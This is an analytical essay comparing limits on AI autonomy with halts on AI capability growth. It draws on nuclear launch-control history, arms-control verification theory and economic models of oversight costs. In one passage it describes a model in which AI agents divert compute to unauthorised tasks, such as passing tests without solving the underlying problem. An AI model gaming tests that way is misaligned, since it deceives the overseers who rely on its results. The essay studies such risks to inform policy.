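# Whether limiting AI autonomy has firmer historical precedent than halting AI capability growth

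## The two kinds of limit and what makes a precedent firm

People can restrict a powerful machine by limiting what it may decide without a person or by stopping anyone from making it more capable. On one reading of history, states and firms have accepted limits on decisions more readily, and kept them longer, than limits on capability. Whether that reading is right matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and companies face the same choice there and AI has little history of its own to guide them.

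The claim is strongest for nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have committed to human control over the use of these weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026.

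None of these governments has stopped improving their nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states kept modernising their arsenals in 2025, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in its 2026 yearbook. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this decline in arms control in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), but still thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear questions. The strongest form of the claim, then, is that governments that refuse to stop improving a weapon will still agree that a machine must not decide to fire it.

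### Caps, halts and access

An *autonomy cap* is a rule that a system may not make certain decisions or take certain actions without a person's involvement, however capable it is. A *capability halt* is a rule or agreement that stops or slows the development of more capable systems. An autonomy cap still lets developers make a system as capable as they can.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil grades its AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Each agent gets separate grades for capability and permission. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. The permission grade runs from A1, where a person invokes the agent for every task, to A5, where people write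 the policies and the agent makes and executes the decisions.

One of these agents supports engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It writes its own database queries, interprets engineering drawings and runs the calculations for sizing equipment. The company rates it C3, which would qualify it to carry out multi-step work under supervision (A3). But it runs at A2, where the agent makes recommendations and people do everything else. The engineers say this is because nobody can check its answers against an external record or undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

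Conversely, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a weak agent can work unsupervised if its task is simple and well defined. They treat autonomy as something a developer chooses without changing the model or its tools.

Capability and autonomy are still partly linked. In ExxonMobil's scheme, capability sets a ceiling on permission, so a C3 agent can never rise above A3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A halt on capability growth therefore limits autonomy indirectly, since few people will delegate work to a system that cannot do it. A cap on autonomy does not limit capability, and it is also easy to lift. ExxonMobil can move an agent from A2 to A3 without changing or even reassessing what the agent can do.

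A third kind of limit, on *access*, governs what a system can reach, such as tools, networks and accounts, and in a wider sense who can reach the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions of catastrophic risk and propose separate remedies for autonomy and access. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can call only a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little harm. Access limits are easy to mistake for limits on capability or autonomy. A government that denies advanced chips to a rival slows only that rival's capability growth. A company that withholds the payment password from an agent is enforcing an autonomy cap by making the forbidden act impossible.

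Arms control has terms for similar distinctions. An *absolute use ban* forbids using a weapon in any circumstances, and a *conditional use rule* permits use under certain conditions. A *possession ban* forbids developing, making or keeping the weapon at all. An autonomy cap is a conditional use rule that requires a person's approval. A capability halt is closest to a possession ban, though it may leave existing systems in place and stop only the next ones.

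Caps on autonomy vary in strength. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves; the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition describes weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Rules often combine the two. ExxonMobil's A3 requires approval for some actions and lets the agent take others without approval as long as someone can reverse them or limit the damage.

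Either arrangement can exist in name only. Human control is *nominal* when a person formally decides, and *effective* when that person has the time, information and independence to decide otherwise. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that control could become merely nominal, because AI shortens the time for judgement and commanders under pressure may choose from options that an algorithm drew up. A government can also keep the decision in human hands but move it to subordinates through *predelegation*, which authorises them in advance to use a weapon in defined emergencies.

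### Why the choice presses in late 2026

AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length to find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with the current tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in 2026. The news site The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

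That difficulty affects capability halts more than limits on autonomy. A halt that takes effect at a certain level of ability requires a working measure of ability, while a rule that a person must approve every payment can apply to any agent without measuring how capable it is.

Some people respond to the pace of AI progress by calling for a halt. Others call for human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes this second case, arguing that people cede more control as systems grow more autonomous. Both camps can cite history, so we need to ask how much each precedent should count.

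### Five tests of firmness

A promise to refrain from something that nobody could do, or that nobody wanted to do, is poor evidence about behaviour under temptation. Five questions help to sort precedents:

1. Did the parties that adopted the limit have the ability to do what it forbade?
2. Did it hold when breaking it would have paid?
3. Did it last?
4. Could others observe whether the parties kept it?
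5. Did it cost the restrained party something?

The question about payoff deserves the most weight. *Costly restraint* is restraint that held even though the restrained party would have gained by breaking it. It is the only kind that gives much guidance about AI, where the gains from breaking a limit may be very large. The question about cost is separate. A limit can be expensive to keep and still not be tempting to break, usually because somebody has attached a penalty to it. A firm that employs a clerk to approve every transaction pays for that each day, but whether it would gain by dismissing the clerk also depends on the fine, the insurance premium and the chance that anyone would notice. A limit kept because of a penalty is evidence of what enforcement can do, but not that the parties would have held back without it.

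How long a limit lasted is also an imperfect measure of how firm it was. A rule may survive for decades because no one had reason to break it, while the parties to a treaty that expired on schedule may have resisted strong temptation throughout its term. Years in force are better evidence when they include a crisis, a change of government or a large improvement in the technology.

ExxonMobil's oilfield agent is a strong precedent on ability, because the company could let it act and chose not to. It is weaker on payoff, because a bad equipment decision would damage valuable wells and endanger staff, so the rule serves the company's interest. We can't tell from this case what the company would do if the approving engineers became the main expense. The engineers who designed the system also don't mean the rule to last, since they built it so that individual workflows can advance to A3 as automatic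 checks improve.

The governments that made the nuclear pledges do possess the weapons, and the principle has survived a change of administration in Washington, but the pledges are loosely defined and outsiders can see very little of how they are kept. SIPRI reports that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume it handles support work, such as maintenance forecasts and training simulators, and not launch authority. They have to assume this because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. There are also no agreed definitions, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia calls human control an important constraint but opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. A pledge this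 loose is easy to make, and any evidence that keeping it has required a government to give something up would have to come from the history of nuclear command.

### Two hazards in arguing from precedent

The historical record covers weapons that were built and used more fully than weapons rejected at the proposal stage. Matthijs Maas makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, and thinks his own survey of delayed and abandoned technologies is probably an undercount as a result. He adds that later observers misread motives. When a state drops a promising weapon because of its risks, people tend to conclude that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had seemed feasible.

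The historical record is probably biased against halts, because a cap leaves evidence such as a regulation, an operating manual, or a person stationed beside a machine that could run without them, while a successful halt leaves only the absence of the technology. Even if caps and halts had held equally often, a count of documented cases would tend to favour caps. But Maas accepts that in some cases the sponsors gave up because they thought the technology unworkable or too expensive, and those cases fail the test of ability or the test of payoff. The possibility of unrecorded restraint also doesn't justify assuming as many hidden halts as an argument needs.

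Nuclear history has a different hazard, its familiarity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it for lessons about AI. Hatz describes large differences that recur across these works. AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count as they do fissile material. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled early nuclear work. AI has uses across the whole economy. It also changes quickly, and there is no shared view of its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Several of the scholars also caution that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test how a different policy would have turned out.

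Commerce may be the most damaging difference between AI and the earlier cases. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, observes that economic incentives to build nuclear weapons are weak, so states had mainly a security problem to solve. Commercial and military competition each drive AI development independently, so an agreement that ended one would leave the other running. Maas also notes that some of the projects states abandoned would have taken a long and uncertain time to complete, with nothing profitable to use along the way, whereas AI companies sell intermediate versions.

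*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deliberately relies on the analogy with nuclear arms control, partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, though it concedes that no analogy is perfect. Shared intuitions make an analogy useful for explaining something, but they are not evidence that the cases will turn out alike. Hatz defends the analogy better, arguing that much of the literature does not need the two domains to match. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry, as well as warnings. One warning is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have locked in an American advantage, and a plan to control any technology can fail for that reason.

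The nuclear launch analogy is misleading in two ways when comparing caps on AI autonomy with halts to capability growth. Launch decisions are rare, and the head of state who makes them has little wish to give up that power. A firm's AI agents may need approval thousands of times a day, from employees whose wages the firm would rather save. A well-kept cap on AI autonomy in launch decisions is therefore weak evidence that a similar cap would hold in office work.

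A halt on AI may be easier to observe than one might expect of software, because large-scale computing is partly visible even when the programs running on it are not. Baker, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. This would still be difficult because chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and hardware controls can't contain a trained model once someone releases its weights, the numbers that make it work. An autonomy cap may be harder to observe, since it can be a single setting inside a company's own system, and an outsider may have no way of knowing that someone has changed it.

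## Theory: why limits on decisions might be easier, or harder, to keep

A government or company can easily accept a limit on AI autonomy that exists only as a software setting, because it can change the setting back. That also gives others little reason to rely on the limit.

### Why a cap is easy to accept

Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have not formally renounced it. A leader who values control for its own sake will keep the decision to launch whether or not a rival does.

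A limit on AI autonomy is also less risky than a halt in development because it leaves the capability intact. If a government requires human approval and then learns that its rival does not, it can drop the requirement the same day. If it has stopped developing AI while its rival carried on, it may need years to catch up.

A developer can also cap its models' autonomy without waiting for an agreement with others. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes between slowing AI development alone and slowing it together. A developer with a lead can use it to work on safety without falling behind, but only until the lead runs out. A developer without a lead can drop out of the race, but whoever stays in will still pose the same risk. Carlsmith therefore wants several parties to slow down together. A developer that caps autonomy, however, can keep improving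 its models at full speed, and the only drawback is slower decisions.

In firms, the wish to stay in control does less to protect limits on AI autonomy, because a director can replace a clerk's approval with an automatic check and still set the policy.

### Why a cap is easy to lift

A cap on autonomy is easy to reverse, which makes it hard to keep once somebody wants to lift it. Restarting a halted research programme takes staff, chips and months of work, during which opponents can object, whereas one engineer may be able to lift a cap in an afternoon. The temptation to lift it also grows over time, because waiting for a person to decide holds up more work as the machine gets faster.

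A party that keeps a limit only in exchange for another's restraint needs some way to check on the other side. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see how to win a war. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

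In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over a dispute. State B can pay a cost *k* to try to arm itself, and the attempt succeeds within one period with probability *λ*. If it fails, state A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B admits inspectors. A can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of them costly. An agreement saves these costs, and A can offer B up to the whole saving, *S*, as a reward for not arming. B will keep the agreement if

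*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *G* is how much better off B would be armed than punished, and *δ* is the weight the states give to the next period. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because A catches the attempt or because B succeeds and A finds out. The right side is what B can expect to gain. The faster B can arm, and the more its new weapons would change the balance of power, the more closely A has to watch.

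B will also refuse inspections that would reveal enough to make attacking better for A than keeping the agreement. So the states can agree if A can watch B well enough from outside, with satellites and spies, or if inspectors can check compliance without learning much else. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the states in the model would always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

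Coe and Vaynman test this on several historical negotiations. The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The same powers failed to limit air forces, because only inspectors could have distinguished military production from civilian. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want France to learn that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who could confirm that the programmes had ended would also have learned how to reach him.

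In talks on the treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later designed a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem has mattered on a large scale. But it may not be the main obstacle today. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only once two governments are willing in principle to make a deal, and finds that this willingness is missing.

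### Which limit is easier to verify

Coe and Vaynman's comparisons suggest that limits on AI autonomy will usually be harder to verify than halts to capability growth. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. They also expect a ban on producing fissile material (the explosive core of a nuclear bomb) to be easier to verify than a ban on making it into weapons, because production needs a few large, slow plants, while weapon-making is small and quick, could happen at many military bases, and looks like ordinary explosives testing.

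A halt on the largest AI training runs resembles the ban on production, since inspectors could concentrate on big data centres. An autonomy cap is more like the ban on weapon-making. To check that a drone cannot fire without a person, an inspector would have to study its control software, and might learn how to defeat the drone. The inspector would also have to repeat the check after every update.

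Halts have a different drawback, which is that they also block civilian uses of a technology. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception*, almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and states want to restrain military competition without losing the civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme solution the interwar powers could have tried, which was to ban the manufacture of all motorised vehicles. Outsiders could have verified the ban easily because they wouldn't have had to tell tank factories from car factories, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of vehicles. Similarly, inspectors verifying a halt on large training runs wouldn't have to tell military runs from civilian ones, but the halt would deprive civilians of the benefits of those runs.

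The model fits software imperfectly. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming usually takes many periods, which gives A time to react. If a government can break a cap at once, *λ* equals 1 and *τ* drops out of the inequality, because there are no failed attempts for A to detect. B will then keep to the cap only if the reward for doing so outweighs the gain from breaking it. They also assume that a newly armed state reveals its strength immediately to gain leverage, but a government that had secretly removed human approval might keep quiet until a war began.

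On the other hand, a side that breaks a cap may gain little if the other side can lift its own cap as soon as it finds out. How much it gains depends on how much damage a surprise could do in the first hours. Verification is a problem only for caps that one party keeps on condition that another does, because a government that keeps a person in charge for its own reasons has no agreement to verify.

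### When mutual restraint is stable

Verification matters most when each side would cheat if it could. People often assume this is true of a race to build superhuman AI, treating it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too.

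In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, one believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. This country can work out its best choice by scoring extinction as 0 and a surviving world that it leads as 1.

If the rival rushes, the country does better to rush too. Finishing first is worth 0.5, while letting the rival finish first is worth at most 0.4, even if the country would be just as happy under the rival's leadership. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world where the two share influence. Holding back is therefore better if the country values that world at more than about 0.56.

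Mutual restraint is stable if the rival reaches the same conclusion. A rival that accepts these figures regards its own project as the more dangerous one. It will therefore hold back if the other country does, as long as it values the shared world at more than about 0.44 times the value of a world it leads. But a government that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, and can cause the race it feared.

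Real governments may not share these beliefs. Suppose one of them thinks the risk of extinction is 5% whoever builds the system and however slowly. Rushing is worth 0.95 to it, and restraint is worth 0.95 times the value of the shared world. Unless it likes sharing influence as much as leading, it will rush whatever the other country does, and would turn down an agreement for both to slow down. Carlsmith accepts that such an actor would make the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. One such government is enough to make both rush, because the other's best response is to rush too.

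The percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows how much a halt depends on shared beliefs about an unfamiliar danger. An autonomy cap depends less on such beliefs. A general can fear a weapon that fires on friendly troops, and a bank can fear an agent that pays the wrong account, without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Much of the damage from these errors falls on whoever removed the person from the decision, so a general or a bank may keep the cap even when a rival drops it.

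### What waiting for a person costs

Firms have to weigh their fear of such losses against the cost of human approval. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this cost will defeat proposals for "tool AI", which would supply information while people approved and carried out every action. Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

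The time needed for human review can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, an insurer's AI agent prepares claims, and a person spends ten minutes checking each one before the insurer pays.

| Agent's time per claim | Total time with the check | Speed-up from removing the check | Reviewers needed to keep one agent busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.2 times | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times | 1 |
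| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 11 times | 10 |

The reviewer does the same ten minutes of work in every row. The insurer can avoid some of the delay by letting the agent start new claims while finished ones wait for review, but then it has to pay enough reviewers to keep up.

Better accuracy also weakens the case for checking. Suppose each check costs an insurer $5 in wages, each error costs it $500, and the reviewer catches every error. If the agent gets 4% of claims wrong, a check saves $20 on average. If the agent gets 0.5% wrong, a check saves only $2.50, less than it costs, and an insurer that counts only its own losses will drop it. The insurer could instead check only large claims, or let a person watch and step in. Either option keeps some human control but covers fewer decisions.

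Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute will learn more efficiently than one that cannot. And since an agent can refrain from acting, it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This is a stronger argument against banning agents than against capping their autonomy. A company can let a system choose its own data and still require a person's approval before it spends money.

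*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, because it is one of the owner's most useful resources. The owner could decline, but commercial pressure is harder to resist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

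### What an economy gives up

A cap that makes sense for one insurer could still be expensive for a whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares an economy in which AI can do jobs by itself with one in which it can only give advice.

Their model begins without AI. Each job involves a problem of random difficulty, and people differ in the share of problems they can solve. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, who spends time on the request whether or not they know the answer. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and reserve the most knowledgeable for the problems those workers can't solve. If workers can solve half their problems alone, and handling a request takes half as long as a job, one adviser can support four workers.

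Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do jobs themselves as "co-workers" or give advice as "co-pilots", while non-autonomous agents can only be co-pilots. In the model, there is more computing power than people can use. When AI is autonomous, the agents that nobody needs as partners do jobs alone, so all the computing power produces something. When AI is non-autonomous, some computing power lies idle, so its price falls to zero and total output is strictly lower than with autonomous AI.

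The least knowledgeable workers nevertheless gain more from non-autonomous AI, because it does not compete with them for routine work and its advice is free. Autonomous AI could do a job itself in the time it spends giving advice, so firms have to pay for that advice. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI can solve 85% of problems and a request for help takes half as long as a job. Under the model's wage formulas, a worker who can solve nothing alone then earns 0.85 with non-autonomous AI and 0.425 with autonomous AI, where 1 is the value of a completed job. The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them to supervise. So do the owners of computing power, who earn nothing from it when AI can only advise. A cap on autonomy would therefore have some influential opponents.

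Several assumptions affect how much weight this can bear:

- An AI agent that fails at a job produces nothing, but does no damage. The model therefore measures what a cap costs and leaves out the harm it might prevent.
- There are always more jobs to do, so nobody becomes unemployed. If displaced workers could not find other work, autonomous AI would look worse for them.
- Computing power is abundant. Ide and Talamàs report that their results on non-autonomous AI also hold, with some qualifications, when it is much scarcer.
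- Firms have at most two layers and all use the same AI. The main comparison between the least and most knowledgeable survives when firms can have more layers.
- Non-autonomous AI can only advise. Most real caps are looser, and let an agent do nearly all of a job before a person approves the result. They should sacrifice less output, at least until people cannot keep up with the approvals.

### Why firms may not hold back together

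Competition can push firms to automate even when they would all earn more if they all held back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a group of firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages. The worker then spends less, but most of the lost sales fall on the firm's competitors.

Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its work, where *s* is the saving and *ℓ* the lost demand per automated task, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* is the difficulty of automating further tasks. The share that would maximise their combined profits is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In one of the paper's illustrations, there are seven firms and AI costs 30% as much as a worker. For each dollar of wages, automation saves 70 cents and removes 35 cents of demand, but the firm that automates loses only 5 cents of that demand.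 Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more, and their workers would be better off, if each automated 35%.

This is harder to escape than Carlsmith's race. A firm in the model automates to the same extent whatever it expects its competitors to do, so a promise of restraint from them does not change its best choice. It also cannot observe or verify how much they automate. More competition and more productive AI both widen the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. More productive AI does so because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, but when they all try, no firm's share grows.

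The model covers jobs in general, but a firm could also save the wage of a person who approves an agent's actions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who show that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

The result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs instead, each firm that automated would create demand for its competitors, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, given how much displaced workers have lost in the past, but they accept that the effect could be too small to detect if new jobs appear quickly enough. Their model is also highly simplified, with identical firms in a single industry making one decision each. In most real industries, workers buy little of what their employer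 sells. This makes the lost demand harder to trace, but it also gives a firm even less reason to hold back, since hardly any of the loss falls on it.

Firms have some reason to keep control of their agents, because an agent that wastes computing power costs them income. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divide their computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When agents divert more power to the unauthorised task, firms hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because profit is part of the agents' objective, this discourages them from diverting more.

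But diversion also increases the risk of a disaster that affects every firm, and each owner ignores their contribution to that risk when deciding how much AI to install. Owners in Pinter's model can pay for verification, but if they all spend more on it, wages rise and undo part of the benefit. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, but an owner acting alone has too little reason to make it.

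A government could change these incentives. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount of the loss it imposes on other firms. Competitors cannot see how much a firm has automated, but a tax authority can demand its payroll records and audit its purchases. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about regulation within countries than between them. Payroll records would show whether a firm still employs someone to approve its agents' actions, but not whether that person has time to read them.

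## Nuclear launch: limits on what machines may decide

Armed forces would save little in wages by automating the approval of a nuclear launch, because few people are involved. Nuclear weapons must always be ready for use but must never go off by mistake. Armed forces have dealt with this problem through rules about who may decide, and as far as outsiders can tell, no state has given the final decision to a machine.

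### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called this problem the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to undermine the other. A bomb in a vault far from any aircraft is safe from a rogue pilot, but an enemy may destroy it before anyone can fetch it.

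The United States at first kept its nuclear weapons in strict civilian custody. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the air force had no atomic bombs of its own. Early bombs also had removable nuclear cores, which the commission could keep in its own stores. This arrangement worked only while a war seemed likely to leave time for a handover. Harry Truman transferred nine weapons to the military in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. By then, new warheads had their cores sealed inside, so the commission could no longer store the cores separately.

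A two-person rule partly replaced custody as a safeguard. Under this rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or be able to launch one alone. In an American Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and a second launch centre normally has to send the same command.

Invented figures can illustrate how such a rule affects both halves of the dilemma. Suppose an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without an order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to launch when ordered.

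| Arrangement | Chance of launch without an order | Chance of no launch after an order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two officers who must both act | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two officers, either of whom can act alone | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring both officers to agree makes an unauthorised launch far less likely but roughly doubles the chance of failing to launch when ordered. Letting either officer act alone reverses both effects. These figures assume that the two officers make mistakes independently, which may not be true of people with the same training looking at the same screen.

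Coded locks were meant to ease the trade-off. In 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, John F. Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for the American weapons assigned to NATO. The lock prevents anyone from arming the warhead without a code held by higher headquarters, and later models disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. Washington can therefore keep weapons near the front without giving up the decision to use them.

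Parts of the armed forces did not welcome these locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the Strategic Air Command kept its missiles' unlock codes set to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s, and Britain still relies on the discipline of its submarine crews.

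All these measures restrain people. They show that governments will go to some trouble to control launch decisions, but for most of this period governments were worried about disobedient officers or thieves.

### Authority given in advance

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take ten to fifteen minutes. If only the president can order a response, an enemy who kills the president first might escape retaliation.

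Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy of predelegation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had written instructions that let them use nuclear weapons against an attack if they had no time or no means to reach the president. Kennedy left the policy in place and Lyndon Johnson renewed it. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that until Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968, the plan for a dead or missing president called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even in response to a conventional or accidental attack.

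But when Barry Goldwater said during the 1964 election campaign that some commanders already had authority to use nuclear weapons, the Johnson administration publicly insisted that the president alone controlled them.

Predelegation does not breach a limit on what machines may decide, because a person still decides. A commander with this authority can doubt a report, try another telephone line, or notice that events differ from those the instructions were written for. The commander can also panic or disobey. A machine will do neither, but it applies conditions that somebody wrote years earlier, and if those conditions are wrong, every copy of the machine will make the same mistake.

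Predelegation does show that a strict limit on who may decide gave way once it threatened the ability to strike back. Eisenhower preferred a higher risk of unauthorised use to the risk that nobody would be left to give the order.

### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union handed part of the same problem to machines. Its Perimeter system, which went on duty in January 1985 after a full test the previous November, was supposed to send out the order for retaliation after an American strike had killed the leaders in Moscow. The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system and described it to the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009). As Yarynich explained it, the sequence was roughly this:

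1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which amounts to permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for the flash, tremor and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew fires command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

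Under Eisenhower's instructions, a commander had to judge whether an attack had taken place and whether the president could be reached. The Soviet Perimeter system left both judgements to sensors and switches, but people still had to activate it beforehand and carry out the launch.

The last step may have been less of a safeguard than it sounds. The officers in the bunker would have been cut off from their superiors, with little evidence beyond the sensor readings and with orders that told them what to do next. Their control could easily have been nominal, in the sense used earlier. But nobody has shown that it was, and if the designers had wanted a machine to do the job, they would have had little reason to put a crew so deep underground just to carry out a signal.

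Yarynich said that the designers of Perimeter had considered a fully automatic version but that the Soviets rejected it. Other former officials gave conflicting accounts to American interviewers in the early 1990s, and some described a trigger that needed no further human action once a leader had switched it on. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How much of it is automatic today is not public.

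Yarynich also defended the system as a brake on hasty decisions. A leader who receives an uncertain warning of attack must choose between launching at once and perhaps losing the chance. If retaliation is certain either way, the leader can wait to find out whether the warning is true. On this argument, automating part of the retaliation gives people more time to recognise a false alarm.

### A false alarm in 1983

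Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell headquarters whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites as the flare of rocket engines.

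Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Engineers could have written a rule that ignored small attacks or waited for radar, but they had not, and the satellite system rated its own alarm as highly reliable. Petrov used knowledge about the world and about the system that had not been programmed into it.

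That is close to the traditional role of a person in the loop. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has meant someone who checks warning system reports and deals with technical faults, as well as someone who decides whether to launch. Petrov did the checking and had no authority to launch. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early warning still divides the work this way, with semi-automated systems detecting and tracking possible launches and operators interpreting them.

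Petrov's case is famous because it ended well, which is one reason to be careful with it. If an officer had ever wrongly confirmed an attack and started a nuclear war, few people would be alive to cite that as evidence against human judgement. Petrov also called his decision a fifty-fifty guess, and thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have passed the alarm on. Doing so might not have led to war, since more senior officers and the Soviet leader would still have had to act on it.

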